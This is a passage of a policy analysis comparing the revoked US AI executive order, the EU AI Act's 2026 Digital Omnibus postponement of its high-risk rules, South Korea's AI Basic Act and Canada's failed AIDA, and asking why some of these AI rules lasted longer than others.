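Executive Order 14409 does not mention discrimination or civil rights. The NSA director classifies models by their hacking abilities, so even severe bias in hiring or lending would not bring a model under the framework. Officials with early access could test it for bias if the developer agreed, but the order does not call for such testing.

Trump's stated reasons fit this choice. He regards defence against foreign hackers as the government's job, and has described many measures against unequal outcomes as ideology that makes AI less accurate and treats people unfairly. His critics reply that a biased model is also inaccurate, and that it harms applicants whether or not anyone intended it to. On either view, separating the two concerns was a political choice, since Biden had already addressed both in one order.

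Rights and safety still appear together in M-25-21, but that memorandum governs only how federal agencies use AI. For developers, rights and safety now fall under separate policies. The security policy is backed by access to unreleased models and, as Anthropic found, by export controls. Civil-rights protection relies on older statutes, under which private plaintiffs can sue after a biased system has harmed them. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among the bills that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but Congress has not passed it.

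## How the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026

The EU's rights provisions and frontier-model provisions are still in the same law, but they now follow different timetables. In July 2026 Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which contain most of the AI Act's protections against discrimination. They left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. In EU usage, an omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once. This one was part of a wider programme to reduce the cost of regulation for companies.

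### Late standards, late authorities and political pressure

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and companies were counting on technical standards to turn them into tests they could carry out. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems.

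Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, whose association represents testing and certification companies, as saying that without national authorities, nobody could approve the outside bodies that have to assess certain high-risk systems.

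Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the governments' delays a more serious problem than the missing standards. Standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the lack of standards made compliance harder and more expensive but not legally impossible. The Act cannot work, however, without authorities to enforce it.

The Commission was also under pressure to make European companies more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a report that excessive regulation was holding them back. In October 2025, the EU's heads of government called for further simplification, including of digital law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. When the Commission asked for views that autumn, several business groups wanted later dates for the high-risk rules,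 while campaign groups and members of the public saw no need for a delay. Small companies mostly wanted guidance and practical support, not changes to the law.

The influence of the US government is harder to establish. The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026) mentions diplomatic pressure as well as pressure from technology companies, but does not describe it. The recitals of the final regulation give only practical reasons, such as delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities. This is weak evidence against American influence, because legislators would be unlikely to record foreign pressure in a recital.

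### From proposal to regulation

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The rules would have applied to Annex III uses, such as hiring and benefits, six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

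The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) came without an impact assessment. The Commission called the amendments "technical in nature" and did not expect them to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. Niestadt notes that EU guidelines require an assessment whenever the Commission can choose between policy options. The decision whether to keep the original date, postpone it or link it to standards looks very much like such a choice.

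The Commission estimated the savings at up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The later dates for high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

The Council and Parliament both preferred fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, the rules could have started before December 2027, but companies would not have known when. The Council and Parliament removed this uncertainty by fixing the start at the latest dates the plan allowed. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for exactly these dates.

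The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but could not agree on AI in regulated products. They reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, according to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

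The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication and six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply. European Parliament Research dates the adoption to 29 May, but the Official Journal of the European Union records the two June decisions and the July signature.

### The new dates

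| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including the fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National programmes for supervised testing of new AI systems ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
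| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Start of enforcement against model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reasons for the delay mostly did not apply to model providers. The Commission supervises these providers itself, so it did not have to wait for national authorities, and the providers had been able to use the Code of Practice since July 2025.

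The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on complaints and on explanations of decisions are in a later chapter, so they have applied since 2 August 2026. A rejected job applicant may still get little from the right to an explanation for now, because that right covers only high-risk systems and the article that classifies hiring tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

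The sixteen-month delay means that some additional systems may never have to meet the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, the rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they started to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment moved this cut-off for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy before the cut-off can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements.

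Suppose a company first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day on sale. Under the new dates, the company can sell it for years without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and groups including Amnesty International, warns that this gives companies a reason to release products early. Many software companies will eventually want to redesign their products, which limits the effect, but the exemption also gives them a reason to delay improvements. For systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits tool, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

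### The two new prohibitions

Parliament and Council also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. They followed the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate or alter:

- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent
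- child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material

For providers, the bans cover two kinds of system. The first is intended for this purpose, such as an app advertised as removing clothes from photographs. The second is a general system, such as an image generator, that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material without significant technical changes. A provider can still sell a general system if the system has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this, such as training the model to refuse these requests or filtering its output. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

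A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system to make such material, so an advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary work does not break them. The ban on intimate images also does not cover cartoons, or edits that do not make an existing picture more explicit, such as a new background.

EDRi accepts that the harms are real but objects that the legislators rushed the bans through even though Article 112 already provided a procedure for reviewing the list of prohibitions. That procedural complaint is fair, but the bans protect people's privacy and dignity more than the 2024 text did, and they began to apply a year before the Annex III rules.

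### Sensitive data, registration and access to documents

Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to use sensitive data to test for bias. The new Article 4a extends that permission to deployers and to providers of models and of systems that are not high-risk. A benefits agency could therefore check whether its fraud tool flags one ethnic group more often than others. The conditions are largely unchanged. The Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity, but the Council and Parliament restored strict necessity.

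EDF objects that people cannot refuse this use of their data, and that the organisations using it will usually decide whether they need it. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted the article to exclude children's data, but it does not. However, the change reduces privacy somewhat in exchange for a better chance of finding discrimination, and non-discrimination is also a fundamental right.

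A more significant weakness is that the wider permission comes with no wider duty to test for bias. If a company suspects that its tool is biased but the tool is not high-risk, it can choose not to test it.

The Commission wanted to end the duty to register Annex III systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and the EU's data-protection authorities opposed that. The legislators kept the duty but shortened the public entry. According to EDRi, the provider no longer has to publish its reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where it sells the system. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and campaign groups cannot, so they will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

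The change to Article 77 is more mixed than its critics suggest, because it may let rights bodies ask about more systems than before, though by a slower route. Market surveillance authorities now handle equality bodies' requests for documents, and EDF fears that they are overstretched and could delay or filter the requests. Under the recitals, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, which helps only those with such a power. But the new wording covers "information" as well as documents, and the main paragraph no longer limits requests to Annex III systems.

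### A pause, a weakening or a missed chance

Supporters of the amendment describe it mainly as a delay. The European Parliament reports that Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the negotiations, said in the June debate, "we are pressing the pause button". The other, Michael McNamara, said they had extended deadlines while preserving the Act's structure. In *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Fazlioglu also finds the overall structure and the risk-based approach intact, although she calls many of the amendments significant.

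Much of the text supports them. The regulation does not amend the articles on risk management, human oversight, deployers' duties or explanations of decisions, and Annex III still lists the same uses. It also keeps the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some companies had lobbied against. EDRi worries that deployers will refer to their data-protection assessment and skip the rest. The new wording allows a cross-reference only where that assessment already meets the duty in question, so skipping the rest would breach the Act, but an authority would have to detect the breach.

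"Postponement" is a less accurate description where the legislators changed the duties themselves. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. EDF gives the example of an official who decides on disability benefits and relies too heavily on an AI recommendation because she does not feel able to question it. The legislators weakened this duty when it was already in force, so this change was not a postponement. The separate duty to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems remains, but it does not apply yet.

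EDRi reports that Germany and industry pressed hard to take AI in machines out of the Act's ordinary high-risk rules, and the final text does so. By August 2028 the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the AI Act's main requirements for providers. These additions need not reflect Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system. A factory could therefore install a robot with an AI safety system without having to give its workers that notice under the AI Act. Annex III still covers software that evaluates or monitors workers, however.

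EDRi and EDF are therefore right that the amendment weakened some protections, and the Commission's forecast that it would not affect fundamental rights is hard to defend. Their case is weaker on the relief for mid-sized companies, which EDRi defines as having fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover under €150 million. These companies can use a simpler form for technical documentation and face lower maximum fines, but the systems they sell must still meet the same requirements.

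The amendment also strengthened enforcement by giving the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, with exceptions for regulated products and police systems, among others. If a model developer sold a hiring tool built on its model, the AI Office would oversee the model's systemic risks and, from December 2027, the tool's compliance with the rules on bias. National authorities would still supervise the employers who used it. The Commission expected the new tasks to require 53 full-time posts, only 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

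The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the amendment for the opposite reason in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls most of the changes cosmetic. She thinks the real problems are in the Act's design, because the same standards have to work for hospitals, schools and police forces, and too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. She adds that complicated rules do not necessarily protect fundamental rights, because they favour companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with them.

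The changes were more than cosmetic. Besides the machinery change, the legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient is not high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. They also told the Commission to limit AI Act requirements for regulated products where other EU laws already give equal protection. Raposo's complaint that few developers can tell whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations is not very persuasive, since a developer far below the threshold does not need a precise figure.

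Her argument is stronger for the Annex III rules, where the legislators changed the date but very little of what providers must do. If late standards were the problem, a later date helps only if the standards arrive. One standard had been published by October 2026, and the standards bodies had about fourteen months left to finish the rest in time for hiring and benefits systems. The new date no longer depends on the standards, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, unless Parliament and Council vote for another delay. The Commission is already reviewing the combined effect of all EU digital laws, and EDF expects that further amendments may follow.

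## Why the EU combination lasted longer

The EU took 250 days to amend the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amendment's entry into force in July 2026. Trump ended Biden's order on the day he took office. The difference has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Why the EU combination would last longer | What to expect if this is right |
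|---|---|---|
| Legal form | One signature ends an order, while changing the Act takes several votes | Inside the US too, rules in statutes outlast rules in orders |
| Source of power | The order borrowed powers from older statutes, while the Act created its own duties and fines | Few duties remain once the order is gone, even if the older statutes are still in force |
| Politics | Republicans attacked the order as a whole | An order on security alone survives better than one that also covers civil rights |
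| Institutions and sunk costs | Authorities and companies had already invested in the Act | Rules with working authorities and finished compliance work survive best |
| Timing | A new president took office less than 15 months after Biden signed | An early change of government ends other instruments too |

### One signature or several votes

A US president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas a Commission proposal to amend the AI Act needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

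Even so, most executive orders survive. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis to estimate how long orders last and what shortens their life. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected her data and extended them to early 2021, counting about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders, or one in four. The share falls to about 19 percent without a single 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders, most of them obsolete.

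Thrower argues that how long an executive order lasts depends on its own characteristics and on the later political climate. According to an unofficial set of study notes, Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, the risk of revocation was 20 percent lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses of Congress, and 30 percent lower for orders based on recent statutory authority. The risk was higher under a president from the other party.

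Biden's AI order had some of the characteristics that usually protect an order. He signed it under divided government, with Republicans holding the House. Its statutory basis was mixed, because the reporting duties relied on a 1950 law, while Congress had passed laws on government AI in 2020 and 2022. Political conditions were much less favourable in January 2025, when Trump, from the other party, took office with Republicans controlling both houses. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on Thrower's study, finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress.

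Lowande and Poznansky found that adding or removing control variables could reverse the direction of most of these effects. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the least sensitive to such changes. But the political scientists Pfiffner and Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017), found that presidents reversed about as many orders a year after a change of party (7.8) as after a handover within the same party (7.1). Biden's AI order was not routine, but they suggest that most orders are.

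Thrower's study also compares executive orders only with one another, so it cannot show that laws last longer. She does say so in a later article, *Trump’s executive orders can make change*, and Biden's AI policy offers a way to check. Trump was hostile to all of it, but its parts had different legal forms. The reporting duty for developers, still only a proposed rule, ended at once. OMB weakened the rules for government AI, which had some basis in statute, and kept the inventories that Congress requires. The parts with more support in statute lasted better, which fits the legal-form explanation.

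But legal form does not explain why Trump wanted to revoke the 2023 order. Trump's own order of December 2020 on government AI was just as easy to revoke, but Biden left it in place for four years.

### Borrowed powers and new ones

The AI Act imposes duties on providers and sets fines for breaching them. Biden's order, though detailed, could only direct officials to use powers that Congress had already granted, such as the power to collect information under the Defense Production Act. The vocabulary of the texts partly reflects this difference. In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) compared the wording of the AI Act with that of Trump's 2025 AI orders. Words such as "compliance", "provider" and "conformity" are prominent in the Act, and "policy", "promote" and "leadership" in the orders. Nizza left Biden's order out of the comparison but describes it as denser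 and more layered than Trump's.

The older statutes that the order relied on outlasted it, so Trump could still have used them to demand reports from AI developers. Biden's instruction on how to use those powers ended with the order. The reliance on older statutes therefore explains why the order left few duties behind, but not why it ended.

One anti-discrimination rule stayed in force after the AI order was revoked, because it rests on the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The rule applies non-discrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems, and it covers hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. The health department proposed it in 2022, before Biden signed the order, so Defense One (2024) overstates the order's role in saying that it had resulted in the final rule by July 2024.

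The source of an instrument's power is hard to separate from its legal form. Unlike an executive order, a statute passed by Congress could have created new duties and prevented a later president from revoking them alone.

### The Republican platform

In their July 2024 election platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order, which they said "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place, they offered AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. Fortune (2024) reports that Trump began signalling a repeal on the campaign trail soon after Biden signed the order.

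The platform's two complaints match the two halves of the order, as do Trump's later reasons for changing policy. Putting both halves in one order may have given opponents of either a reason to reject the whole. A Republican who worried about biological weapons but disliked diversity programmes had no separate order on biological weapons to defend.

Biden's cybersecurity order of 16 January 2025 offers a rough comparison. It included measures on AI and computer security but had no civil-rights programme like the AI order's. TechTarget's *EU, U.S. at odds on AI safety regulations*, published in the week of Trump's inauguration, notes that Trump had not revoked it. In June 2025 he amended it, cutting some of Biden's measures and keeping others. Its partial survival is what one would expect if the civil-rights provisions had made the AI order a target. However, cybersecurity was also a less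 partisan subject, and the cybersecurity order did not require AI developers to report on their most capable models.

Trump could also have amended the AI order to delete sections 7 and 8 and keep the reporting duty. Presidents amended 21 percent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31 percent, according to *Between Two Fires*. Trump instead ended both the sections and the reporting duty, and was slow to replace the duty. Within weeks of the order, Republicans in Congress had objected to its use of the Defense Production Act for reasons unrelated to civil rights. The reporting duty would therefore probably have ended even if it had been issued in a separate order.

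Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden's sweeping unilateral order "quickly politicized this issue" and stopped growing bipartisan momentum in Congress. On this view, the order's legal form affected its politics, because acting alone gave the other party no share in the policy.

The AI Act also had political opponents, but they could not easily get the whole law repealed. Legislators could give business groups later dates for the high-risk rules without changing the duties for general-purpose models. Combining fundamental rights and systemic risk in one EU law therefore did not expose both to the same attack.

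### Offices, staff and compliance work

People who have set up an enforcement authority or paid for compliance may resist losing that investment. At first sight, the 2026 amendment fits this explanation, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules, for which many countries had no enforcement authority, and left unchanged the model rules, which the AI Office already supervised.

However, the reason seems to have been readiness rather than resistance from people with something to lose. Several business groups asked for the delay, even though some companies had spent money preparing for the original dates. Money spent on compliance gives a company little reason to defend a law if most of the cost is still to come. That spending may matter more in the future. The industry analyst Steven Dickens told TechTarget in January 2025 that multinational companies might follow the stricter EU rules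 everywhere. If they do, repeal would save them less. But Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs said in the same article that some companies were already keeping products out of the EU, and those companies would gain from repeal.

The US evidence supports this explanation somewhat better. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which employed specialists and had agreements with companies, was renamed but continued testing models. The Trump administration also kept impact assessments, most of which agencies had already completed under M-24-10, but cut back appeals and opt-outs, which many systems still lacked. OMB may have kept what agencies had already built, or it may have preferred internal risk management to individual rights.

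Lowande and Poznansky also find that presidents are less likely to revoke orders whose effects are hard to undo, such as those that transfer land or deploy troops. They treat delegations of authority and the creation of task forces as easy to undo. Much of Biden's AI order consisted of instructions to write reports, publish guidance and coordinate. Trump could reverse these without dismantling anything large.

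### Fifteen months

Biden signed the order 448 days before Trump's inauguration. If a president with views similar to Biden's had taken office, the order would very probably have survived longer, and the Commerce Department would have had time to finish its reporting rule.

New presidents do not usually revoke their predecessors' orders immediately. According to Good Authority, only 5 percent of the reversals since Harry Truman came in a new president's first 30 days, and 14 percent in the first 60. Reagan held the record for the first 60 days, with 22 reversals. Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda on a single day in 2025. The older figures exclude memoranda, but the difference is still large. The president who revoked the AI order was unusually determined to undo his predecessor's work.

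The AI Act has not faced a comparable change. Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 election, but Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had proposed the Act, stayed on as Commission president. The EU's timetable created a different risk. Parliament and Council adopted the Act in 2024 but gave companies until August 2026 to prepare for the Annex III rules, so opponents had two years to ask for more time. Biden had set many deadlines within a year, and agencies had therefore finished much of their work before he left office.

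### South Korea and Canada

Two other countries tried to deal with both concerns in one text, and both did so through their parliaments.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists protecting human rights and dignity among the Act's purposes, alongside national competitiveness. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including hiring, loans, criminal investigations, school assessment and decisions by public bodies. Companies that provide such systems must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and keeping people in control. They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

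Article 32 covers the most capable systems, those whose training compute exceeds a threshold that the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations, the same number Biden used. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. South Korea therefore has a close counterpart to each half of the American combination, and some of its duties go further.

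The law also survived a change of president. The National Assembly passed it almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party took office in June 2025, less than five months after the law was promulgated, and his government brought it into force on schedule. The National Assembly has since amended it once, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. In November 2026 the national AI strategy committee decided that it would generally revise existing laws, including this one, before writing new ones (Kim 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

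South Korea's law combined the two concerns and outlasted a change of president soon after its adoption, so the combination does not by itself make an instrument short-lived. The case does not show that a statute can survive a hostile president, because Lee's party held a majority in the Assembly in 2024 and had voted for the law, so he had little reason to attack it.

The law has also required little of companies so far and rarely costs them anything, so they have less reason to campaign against it. The government has suspended fines for at least a year and investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human-rights violations, according to Digital Today. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. A lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) complained in November that it was unclear who had which duties, and that people harmed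 by an AI agent lacked adequate remedies.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27 alongside a new privacy law, was never passed. It would have required those responsible for high-impact systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and of "biased output" (unjustified adverse treatment on grounds such as race or sex). NYCU, a Taiwanese university, notes that the Korean law resembles the Canadian bill in several respects, including its definition of high-impact systems. The original text had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the government proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments did not single out the most capable systems by training compute, so the bill is only a partial match for the other three instruments.

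Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025, and the governor general ended the parliamentary session at his request. That ended every government bill still before Parliament, including the privacy law in C-27, so combining rights and safety did not directly cause the bill's failure. Why the bill had made so little progress in two and a half years is less clear. Critics objected that the government had consulted too few people and had left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. The Liberals won the April 2025 election, but their new AI minister said the bill would not come back in its old form.

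| Instrument | Legal form | Rules for powerful models | Change of government | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Reports, mainly above 10²⁶ operations | Hostile president | Revoked |
| AI Act | EU regulation | Risk assessment and mitigation, presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations | None comparable | In force, with many rights duties postponed |
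| AI Basic Act | Statute | Risk management above 10²⁶ operations | New president whose party had voted for it | In force, with fines suspended |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill | Proposed duties for general-purpose systems | Same party stayed in office | Never became law |

Canada's example shows that legal form explains only part of the difference. A statute is hard to repeal once enacted, but a government first has to get it through parliament, whereas Biden's order took effect the day he signed it.

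### Few cases and a young law

Four instruments are too few to separate five explanations, especially as one of the four never took effect. The two statutes that survived each created their own duties, gave authorities a legal basis and could be changed only by a parliament. Biden's order had none of these advantages, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Comparing rules within the US helps, because they took different legal forms under the same president, but there are only a handful of them.

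The AI Act is also young. By December 2026 it had been in force for 28 months, about twice as long as Biden's order lasted. No majority hostile to the whole law has yet controlled both Parliament and Council. If one did, the Act's legal form would slow repeal but not prevent it.

Both instruments came under political pressure at about the same age. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act less than 16 months after it entered into force. Trump could act alone, but the Commission had to negotiate, and the negotiations led to later dates and some weaker duties. This is reasonable evidence that legal form mattered, although the Commission had never wanted to repeal the Act.

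The postponement is a more serious problem for the claim that the EU's rights provisions lasted longer. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, but a European benefits agency does not have to carry out its first fundamental rights impact assessment until December 2027. American federal agencies carried out many assessments under M-24-10 and must still carry them out under the memorandum that replaced it. For people whose benefits depend on a public authority's AI system, the revoked order may so far have led to more checks than the law still in force. In private hiring, neither instrument has yet imposed its own duty on employers to check CV-ranking tools for bias.

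### Whether Congress could have done it in 2023

If legal form mattered as much as these comparisons suggest, Biden's best course would have been a statute. Thierer thinks Congress was moving towards one until the order interrupted it. There was some bipartisan interest in legislation. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing body for developers of advanced general-purpose models and for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

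Congress faced larger obstacles to passing a comparable law than the EU did. Republicans controlled the House, and Democrats had 51 of 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The House had no Speaker for three weeks in October 2023 and elected one five days before Biden signed his order. The EU needed 38 months to get from the Commission's draft to the signed Act. If Congress had started when ChatGPT appeared and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in January 2026, a year into Trump's second term.

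The civil-rights half would have been particularly difficult to pass. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms, but the full House never voted on it. In June 2024 members removed the civil-rights section from a similar bill to win support, and the committee still cancelled its vote. Biden's AI order does not explain these failures, since the first came more than a year before it.

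Republicans later failed to pass the AI law they wanted, too. After the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to *The executive order that proved Brussels right*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry. Trump then turned to an executive order, which the firm calls fast but constitutionally fragile.

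A narrower law was more realistic in 2023. Congress might have written the reporting duties for the most capable models into a statute, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, which usually passes with votes from both parties. Such a law would have kept the systemic-risk half of the combination and left civil rights to older statutes.

Even a statute covering both fundamental rights and systemic risk would have depended partly on the president for enforcement. Trump could have told federal agencies to give low priority to cases under an AI civil-rights law, as he did with disparate-impact cases. Unless Congress had also given people a right to sue, a job applicant would have had to wait for an agency to act.
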